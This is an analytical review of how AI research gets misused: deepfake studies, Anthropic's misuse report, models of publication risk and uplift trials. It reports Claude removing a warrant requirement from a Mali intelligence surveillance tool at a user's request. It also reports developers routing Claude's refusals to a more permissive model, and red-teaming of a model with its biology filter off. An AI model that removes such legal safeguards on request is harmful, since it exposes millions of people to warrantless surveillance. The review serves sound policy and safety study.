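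*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes in posts collected over 41 days in early 2026 from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask one another for such material. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. That comparison exaggerates the change, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, and 4chan has no such rule. Even so, thousands of the deepfakes showed private individuals. Detection software attributed more than 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and two-thirds of the videos to Wan, another open model.

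Sexualised images come from company-hosted chatbots as well as open-weight models. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok runs on its company's own computers, so the company could have blocked the requests. According to Euronews (2026), people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of US high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

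The research reduced the skill and time needed to fake nude photographs. It didn't create the demand, since people had long been making such fakes with ordinary image editors. The task became far easier for a teenager with a classmate's photograph, but only slightly easier for an expert with an image editor.

The European Union has responded by restricting deployment. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems that companies put on the EU market for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safety measures against it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

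On the day the ban took effect, researchers working for Green members of the European Parliament checked the ten most popular "nudification" websites and found nine still online. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had received 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge the law, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* had reported earlier in the year that national regulators did not yet know how they would divide the work with the EU's AI Office. Safety measures also offer little protection with open models, because people can run the models at home without those measures.

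### Biological research on Claude

A company that runs a model on its own computers can observe uses that never appear in a patent or on a public forum. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers accounts the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used the company's model, Claude, for work that could have supported biological weapons.

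Two cases concerned changes that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks of planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on newer models limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In a third case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 and took about an hour to draft a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and one of these projects explicitly aimed to find painkillers and antidepressants.

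The filters did not block the poxvirus application and let most of the toxin work through. Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep beginners away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but the people doing this work were trained scientists studying something else.

The requests alone did not show what the work was for. The proposed poxvirus project, for example, would remove a gene and confirm that the virus became weaker. The result would help someone develop a safer virus for a vaccine, but it would also show someone who wanted a harmful virus which gene to keep. Anthropic adds that a competent weapons programme would avoid stating its purpose and might not tell its own scientists. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even an honest researcher might be wrong about what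 the work was for.

Anthropic had to rely on circumstances instead. The researchers behind the chikungunya application appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Several users hid their identities and locations. One asked Claude to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Military institutes also work on vaccines, and scientists often keep unpublished results private. Concealment is especially weak evidence, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, and any scientist there who wanted to use it had to hide, whatever their subject. Together, the facts are more suspicious, but Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so these are cases of possible misuse.

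Intent was much clearer in a surveillance case from the same document. A subscriber who probably worked as a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The case is far stronger evidence than a patent because it shows what the builder wanted and what the software did. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the system, which runs on local models.

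The five biological cases do not show how often such cases occur, because Anthropic chose its most notable examples. The company came closer to measuring frequency when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many, and it gave no comparable figure for scientists in the United States or Europe. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the dual-use share was unusual or typical of any large group of biologists.

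Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because the scientists might come to harm if identified. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company publishes claims that "cannot be verified". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks took the document more seriously and told The New York Times that its examples were "chilling" (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He had reviewed the document before its release, but that is not the same as reviewing the conversations behind it.

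Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users. However, it disclosed several facts that reflect poorly on it. For instance, after it banned the accounts connected with the chikungunya work, the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the project's research papers. The company took the cases as evidence that worrying research was going on and that the researchers wanted to use its models. It did not claim that Claude had brought anyone close to a weapon.

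### Uses that leave no record

The drug designers whose program proposed the nerve agent VX had only imagined a misuse. Patents, download counts and company logs record what other people later did with research. They also include uses too routine for a case report, such as yet another patent for tracking shoppers.

Each kind of record has its own gaps. An intelligence agency is unlikely to patent its best methods, and a patent that builds on a paper appears about three to four years after it. Because of this delay, Kalluri and colleagues left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of their comparison of decades, and a similar study today would find little about the most recent language models. Counts from public forums omit private groups.

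A company's logs cover only the use of its own service. The developers who served the chikungunya researchers changed their software so that any request Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. Without an investigation, Anthropic would have seen only that the requests had stopped. It could not have seen any requests to an open model running on a laboratory's own computers.

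None of these studies measured the benefits of the research they traced. The patent team did not count the accidents that pedestrian detection prevented, and Anthropic did not estimate what the toxin research might contribute to pain relief. So their figures can show that a harmful use is common, but not whether the world would have been better off without the research.

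## Formal models and arguments about when research does more harm than good

Judging whether a piece of research did more harm than good requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the alternative, so philosophers, economists and computer scientists try to infer it using models and arguments. Six of these recur in disputes over AI research, and each has a premise that fails in some cases.

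### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A publication can equip attackers and warn defenders at the same time. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which effect is larger.

An attacker gains little from a publication if he would have had the knowledge anyway, through his own research or from other attackers. He also gains little if he can't understand it or lacks the money or skills to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it. In AI, publishing a new idea mostly helps strong research groups, publishing code helps weaker ones, and publishing trained weights helps anyone who can't afford the training.

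The same factors apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people will work on a defence once they know of the danger, whether an effective defence exists, and how much it costs to spread.

All of these favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, the repair removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the repair. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, because this is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publication therefore tends to improve security if the software's maker has had time to prepare a repair.

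Knowledge about dangerous biological and chemical agents can help attackers more than defenders. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, so knowing how to make them more dangerous may help defenders very little. The structure of a new nerve agent shows a chemist what to make, but it doesn't provide an antidote or a way to get one to victims in time. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

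Persuasion and impersonation are hard to defend against for another reason. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no update can fix and few people would want to give up. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but it would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes raise false alarms. Warning the public about fake text may also lead people to distrust true information.

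Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that makes misuse worse could still be worth publishing.

The weak point is the step from a list of factors to a verdict, because the factors have no weights and change over time. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, report that attackers once needed days or weeks to turn a published patch into an attack and now need hours. AI agents also let several attackers find the same flaw cheaply. The case for openness is therefore weaker than it was in 2020 even for software, where it is strongest, although defenders have the agents too. Bengio and colleagues leave open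 which side gains more. They note that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, a problem that doesn't hold attackers back.

The phrase "offence-defence balance" can also refer to the ease of attacking, the amount of damage or the power to coerce. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore puts more value on working out how AI will shift the balance than on reaching an overall verdict. This is also more useful for a reviewer, who has to judge the effect of one paper rather than whether a whole field favours attackers.

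### The unilateralist's curse

Several laboratories often have similar results, and any of them can publish without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many releases even when everyone involved cares only about the common good. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the value of the prize.

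Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that its true value is −1. Each laboratory estimates this value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is positive. This happens only if the error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. Most laboratories are therefore likely to judge correctly, but the most optimistic one determines whether the model is released. If there are five laboratories and their errors are independent, the probability that none of them releases the model is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the probability that at least one does is 58%. With ten laboratories, that probability rises to 82%.

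Something like this happened in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding was futile. Whether or not they were right about the risk, one team that disagreed with OpenAI was enough to make such a model public.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. First, the laboratories can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may spread the dangerous information. Second, each laboratory can raise its threshold for release by asking what the release would be worth if every other laboratory had judged it more pessimistically. If the true values of possible releases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 for two laboratories and 1 for four. Third, the laboratories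 can leave the decision to a vote, an existing authority, or an arbitrarily chosen member of the group.

These remedies sometimes stop a good release. The table shows the model's results for five laboratories when a release's true value is −1 and when it is +1.

| Rule | Chance of release if worth −1 | Chance of release if worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory releases if its estimate is positive | 58% | over 99% |
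| Any laboratory releases if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen laboratory decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority must have positive estimates | 3% | 97% |
| All five must have positive estimates | under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote blocks few good releases in this example, but it blocks more when the benefit is smaller. A release worth +0.5 would go ahead 83% of the time under a majority vote, compared with more than 99% if any laboratory could act alone. Voting also delays the benefit. Requiring all five laboratories to agree is the worst rule for good releases, because the most pessimistic laboratory can then block a release that the other four support. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An ethics process in which any one reviewer can block a project has the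 same problem.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI laboratories, because their researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. If all five laboratories made exactly the same error, the chance of a bad release would be 16%, the same as with one laboratory. A vote would not lower that chance, because the majority would share the mistake. A vote among laboratories able to release a capability also excludes any that considered it too dangerous to build, and so leaves out some of the people most worried about it.

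Another objection draws on historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. They also suggest that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse, but is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality. AI companies have a further reason to release, which is the hope of revenue.

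### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A laboratory with many rivals may draw the opposite lesson and decide that restraint is pointless. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* illustrates the argument with a remark about arms sales that Tony Blair made in 2002, when he was Britain's prime minister. Applied to research, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If we don't make this discovery, someone else will.
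2. They will do so soon enough that the delay doesn't matter.
3. Their discovery will have the same consequences as ours.
4. Therefore, our work does no additional harm.

The first premise is often true in AI, but it justifies little unless it specifies when others would make the discovery. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls the version without a date the "eventual" fallacy. Given unlimited time, someone will discover everything, so the argument would excuse any research. One of his examples is a physicist who sees how to double the power of a hydrogen bomb and thinks that others are at least five years behind.

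Under the second premise, those five years don't matter. If the other two premises hold, the physicist's work does make a difference, but only until the rival catches up. The harm attributable to a discovery is therefore the harm it does before someone else would have made it. For a steady harm, this is the harm per year multiplied by the number of years until then. If a new tool lets criminals steal $10 million a year, and a rival would have published it 18 months later, the first publisher is responsible for $15 million in thefts, much less than the total that will ever be stolen with the tool.

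The size of the harm also depends on what else happens in the interval. If banks introduce a complete defence just before the rival would have published, the early publication caused every theft. A catastrophe within the 18 months counts in full, because a later discovery doesn't undo it. Proponents of the argument tend to forget that the same subtraction applies to benefits. If a laboratory excuses the harm because a rival was 18 months behind, it can't also take credit for all the lives its discovery will save.

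The third premise fails if the rival would have added better safeguards, shared the result with fewer people or left out the code. It also fails if the first laboratory's announcement makes its rivals hurry. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the whole argument for publication decisions, because every laboratory in the field could use the same excuse. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is better for a conference or a professional body, which can set a rule for many laboratories. A small team that nobody will imitate still needs to know how much difference its own restraint would make.

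Koepsell offers a rough test that scores three things out of 100: the likelihood that others will discover and use the dangerous thing, the potential benefit of investigating it now, and the risk. Research is justified if the first two scores add up to more than the third. He applies the test to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. Ice-nine scores 99 for likelihood, 0 for benefit and 100 for risk, so the research fails the test. But Koepsell also says the likelihood rises to 100 over a long enough time, and then a benefit of 1 would justify making ice-nine. The test therefore needs a time limit to avoid the fallacy it was meant to expose.

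Some people also have to wait longer than others for a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models an AI company that can withhold a powerful model or release its weights. A state agency may soon steal the model or build its own, while a small hospital's security staff may have to wait much longer. If a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release therefore raises the group's expected benefit at that point by e^(−λt) times the model's usefulness.

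Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, after one year, release would have added 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For petty criminals with no other way to get such a model, it would have added almost 100%. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" is therefore stronger for sophisticated attackers than for petty criminals, and withholding a model can hold back defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at.

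Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions to find out which policy is best overall. Open weights with removable safeguards came first in 44% of them, a head start for defenders followed by open release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 8% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. The model is most useful as a list of things to measure, such as how quickly each group finds a substitute.

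*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. Faster science brings better health and higher incomes sooner, but it also lets many more people engineer deadly viruses sooner. Leaving aside civilisation-ending catastrophes, Clancy finds that the benefits outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers raise annual mortality by less than roughly 0.15%. The forecasts he considers best are substantially lower.

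The answer becomes much less clear once the model includes the end of civilisation, because it then depends on forecasts that differ widely. Clancy relies on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term predictions, debated such risks at length. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for this to be true.

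### The Collingridge dilemma

All of these calculations require an estimate of future harm, which is hardest to make at the start of a project. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, summarises the main idea of David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* as a trade-off between knowing a technology's impact and being able to influence its course.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why technologies are hard to control. A young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only when people build products with it and use them on a large scale. By then, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is expensive. The fine-tuning method LoRA fits this pattern because its role in sexual deepfakes became obvious only when anyone could use it.

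The dilemma assumes that a technology's harms become known late and that control fades as the technology spreads, but neither is always true. The harms of the face-swapping program DeepFaceLab were known early, and a company that keeps a model on its own computers can still block a use years after launch. The dilemma is therefore most severe for general methods and open weights.

Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with more recent efforts to make innovation responsible and accountable. Hähnel similarly concludes that institutions need to be able to respond quickly to uses that nobody can foresee, because such uses are difficult to prevent. In AI, this favours staged release and gated access, because a laboratory can stop a rollout or revoke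 access. It does not help with a published idea, which cannot be withdrawn.

### Freedom of inquiry and precaution

Some scientists reply that none of this is their responsibility. In their view, research finds out how the world works, and engineers, companies and politicians decide what to do with the findings. They also argue that restricting research would mean policing thought and would prevent benefits that nobody can predict.

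Koepsell agrees that having officials look over scientists' shoulders is "tricky at best, Orwellian at worst". He answers that people can be free from regulation and still have moral duties. He is reluctant to limit theoretical inquiry, but thinks scientists may have a duty not to spread knowledge of something sufficiently deadly. This distinction considerably weakens the case for unlimited freedom, because the right to ask whether a small language model could control a computer worm does not include a right to post the worm online.

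Thomas Douglas examined four arguments for letting scientists ignore the possible misuse of their work. He found the most promising to be a division of moral labour, in which scientists make discoveries and other people deal with the consequences. He concluded that even this argument supports only a very weak form of the position, with little practical importance for dual-use research. One difficulty is that the division works only if someone else does deal with the consequences, and Koepsell pointed out in 2009 that no regulator had to approve research whose only effects on people were indirect.

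A related defence is that the researcher meant well. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle for the Soviet army. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* quotes him as saying in 2006 that he did not worry when people used his guns for "national liberation or defence", but that the killing of peaceful people distressed him. He didn't intend those killings, but he could hardly have been surprised that people used a cheap, reliable rifle to commit them.

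Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* applies this to effects that scientists do not intend but could readily foresee. When the danger is clear, as it is with experiments that make viruses deadlier, scientists can't excuse themselves by saying that they didn't intend the misuse or that preventing it is someone else's job. Most people already judge careless drivers this way. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas describes a tension between this responsibility and scientists' autonomy. If scientists won't consider the consequences of their work, someone else has to, and that person will want a say in the research.

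This standard depends on what a careful researcher could have foreseen, which is partly a factual question that surveys and prediction exercises can address. It can't reasonably extend to the inventors of LoRA, unless responsibility means only a duty to help once the harm is known. Koepsell goes further than most and would make scientists legally liable for reckless or negligent releases. The threat of prosecution might make researchers more careful, but it could also discourage them from writing down their worries.

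The precautionary principle would allow restrictions before anyone has proved a danger, if the possible harm is serious enough. But stopping research can also cause serious harm. A ban on toxin research might prevent a weapon, but it might also prevent a painkiller, and the principle alone doesn't show which uncertain harm should count for more. Williams-Jones warns that too little precaution makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm and that too much lets fear constrain research. He recommends responses in proportion to the risk, which is sensible, but institutions would still have the problem of estimating that risk.

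### Developing protective technology first

Funders and laboratories could change the order in which technologies arrive instead of stopping dangerous work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "differential technological development" in his book *Superintelligence*. Introducing their preprint on the concept, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explain that people typically use it to argue for speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) compare this with developing low-emission technologies to curb climate change. The approach requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and Sandbrink et al. argue that both are sometimes possible.

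In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful techniques from harmful ones, writing that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He also wrote that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that a delay of several years could now be quite valuable, because advanced AI might produce defences in that time. The same reasoning applies to the argument that someone else will do the research anyway.

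Some protective work also helps attackers. *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) argues that no weapon is inherently defensive. AI has a milder version of the problem. The team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When they used it to discard the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same.

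Protective research can create its own justification. After doctors eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept samples of the virus. Some scientists later argued for keeping the samples to develop treatments in case terrorists obtained the virus. Koepsell objects that the world would not have needed this research if the two governments had destroyed their samples. His objection is weaker where attackers can obtain the means of attack without the defenders' help, as with flaws in ordinary software.

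Economists have also argued for faster growth. Clancy describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth increases the danger each year, but it may shorten the dangerous period enough to reduce the total risk. In that case, slowing everything down would be a mistake, because it would also delay protective technology.

Cybersecurity offers the clearest current example of putting protection first. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, it gave selected partners early access. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used this access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Landolt's team also modeled such head starts as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write,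 test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it.

When both sides received each new AI model at the same time, attacks became about a quarter more frequent as models advanced from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and the defender was hardly better off. When only the defender had Mythos Preview for the first 24 weeks, attacks were about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. The defender benefited from getting the better model first, because giving it to both sides also helped the attacker develop a working attack sooner.

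Landolt and colleagues estimated how fast each AI model lets people work by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and judge from benchmark results. They had no data on what delay costs a company, so they chose a value for which a window of intermediate length was best. The 24-week window is therefore not a recommendation, although some head start remained the best policy in at least 80% of the runs in which they varied the estimated abilities.

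A more serious limitation is that the attacker in this game can't get a comparable AI model elsewhere during the head start. Commey's model allows attackers to find a substitute. If defenders need five months on average to put a new AI model to use, and attackers need just over a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start gives defenders a 70% chance of being protected in time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%, and a longer head start barely raises it.

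## Surveys and prediction exercises: how well harmful uses can be foreseen

Most arguments about restricting research assume that somebody can foresee the harm. Researchers can look for harmful uses by thinking through the consequences of their own work, describing a likely attacker, consulting experts, or attacking a system themselves. They can also run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. Few studies have compared the resulting predictions with what later happened.

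### What researchers say about their own work

In a 2023 study, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from several branches of the field. The interviewees thought it was important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of a formal process and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication.

Kaffee and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey of people who work on language technology. Of the respondents, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, 32% said they did nothing, which was the most common answer. Another 23% chose tasks that seemed unlikely to cause harm, such as "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised". They did not explain how they recognised such tasks. LoRA, which people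 later used to make sexual deepfakes, would probably have looked safe by this standard.

Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they gave text generation an average of 3.8, lower than the 4.1 for research on ethics. Text mining and retrieval came last at 2.7, although respondents named surveillance as its main harm. These averages are rough, because 48 people divided their answers among 11 areas, and they date from 2022. People who answer a notice about misuse are probably more concerned about it than their colleagues, so researchers in general may pay it even less attention than the respondents did.

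Impact statements provide a larger sample. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include one. Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) sorted the consequences described in a sample of these statements. Common subjects included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. The statements varied in how specific they were and how certain their authors sounded. Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of that year's papers and found that authors differed in their willingness to discuss harms as well as benefits. Some, especially those with theoretical results, wrote that they foresaw no consequences or that the question did not apply.

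That answer is often honest, as the Collingridge dilemma would suggest, but it makes the statements least informative about general methods. Authors also have little reason to describe a serious misuse in detail while reviewers are deciding whether to accept their paper. The two analyses show what authors were willing to write in 2020, but not how well they predicted harms, because neither analysis included a check of whether the harms later occurred.

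### Describing an attacker and playing one

Threat modelling replaces the question "could someone misuse this?" with narrower ones. The analyst describes a particular attacker, including their knowledge, money and aims, and lists the stages they would have to complete. This shows where new research or a new AI model could help the attacker. Help with an easy stage changes little if the attacker would still fail at a harder one.

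Predictions of harm depend on which attacker the analyst has in mind. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a person acting alone mainly gains information and help with problems, but still has to do the physical work. An organised group can combine the information with its members' skills and equipment. Insiders can get around checks that would stop a stranger. A state programme may gain relatively little because it already knows so much, but a small improvement could matter more for it than a large one would for a beginner. A threat model based on a lone beginner is therefore of little use for assessing the scientists whose requests Anthropic found in its logs.

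A pre-mortem works in the opposite direction, starting from an imagined disaster and tracing the decisions that led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, applies this method to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur. Committing to predictions in writing is better than issuing a general warning, but these will test the method on only one event, and nobody can score them until that attack has happened.

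In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to get a system to do something harmful. Companies often bring in outside specialists to do this before a release. In April 2026, SecureBio, which works to prevent biological disasters, had access for about a week to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the usual filter on biological content. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of expert knowledge. Its results on longer tasks it carried out as an agent were strong but less conclusive.

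Red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, because one success is enough. Failing to find the capability is much weaker evidence that it is absent, since another team might have succeeded with a different approach or more time. Even a success does not show how much the model would help a person who already has a search engine. Measuring that requires a comparison group.

### Uplift trials on a screen

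The label "uplift study" covers several kinds of comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because the label does not specify the study's design, what the study estimates, or whether the effect is an improvement. These details matter because trials of similar models have produced very different results.

Trials run entirely on a computer have found some of the largest effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not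 making full use of the models.

*Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 matched pairs of people at penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. One person in each pair used a language model and the other did not. The average scores were 66 with a model and 27 without, and the person with the model did better in 18 pairs. An AI agent working alone scored 76. But the people without models found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, 11 of them serious, so a defender who relied only on AI-assisted testers would have left these unfixed.

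These results are easier to apply to cybersecurity than to biology, because breaking into a computer is work done on a computer, while a correct answer about a virus is only part of what someone would need to make one.

Planning exercises are somewhat closer to an attack. In an early one, the research institute RAND used 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased Amazon model by asking 527 people with limited scientific training to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only public tools such as internet search, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and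 revised its plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people used the model to write a new plan and when they used it to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

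The trial also showed why a model's apparent expertise is a poor substitute for comparing plans made with and without it. In all four areas, the experts rated some of the model's instruction as good as an expert's. In biology they gave this rating to 19% of the plans that people had made with the model, yet there was no material uplift. A result below the threshold can still reflect some help from the model. In the chemical exercise, help with revising the operational parts of a plan came close to the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' scores were predictions of what would work.

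A small trial can support even less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners had five hours to plan a hazardous biological task, using either the company's new model, Beam, or another model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offered beginners material uplift. This conclusion is too strong, because a very small trial can easily miss a real effect, and a comparison of two models can't show how much either one adds to an internet search. The comparison is better suited to testing whether releasing Beam would increase the risk when people can already use Kimi K3.

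### A randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of hands-on dual-use biology, held in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and gave the participants safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

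Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

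That measure was completion of the three most important tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The models gave no detectable advantage, but so few people finished that the estimate is very imprecise. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

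The other results slightly favour the models. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 69% against 55%, which just missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the chance of success.

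Success was concentrated in a few people. If success on one core task had been unrelated to success on the others, the rates for the separate tasks imply that about 2% of the group with models and 1% of the other group would have completed all three. In fact, 5% and 7% did, either because these people were unusually capable or because one task helped them with the next. People like these are more relevant than the average beginner to the risk from a determined attacker, but nine successes are too few to show how much models help them.

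Biologists disagreed about why the models had helped so little. One explanation was that the participants lacked tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another by reading the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that began with choosing the right materials and method, which required no manual skill. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones and then used those. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

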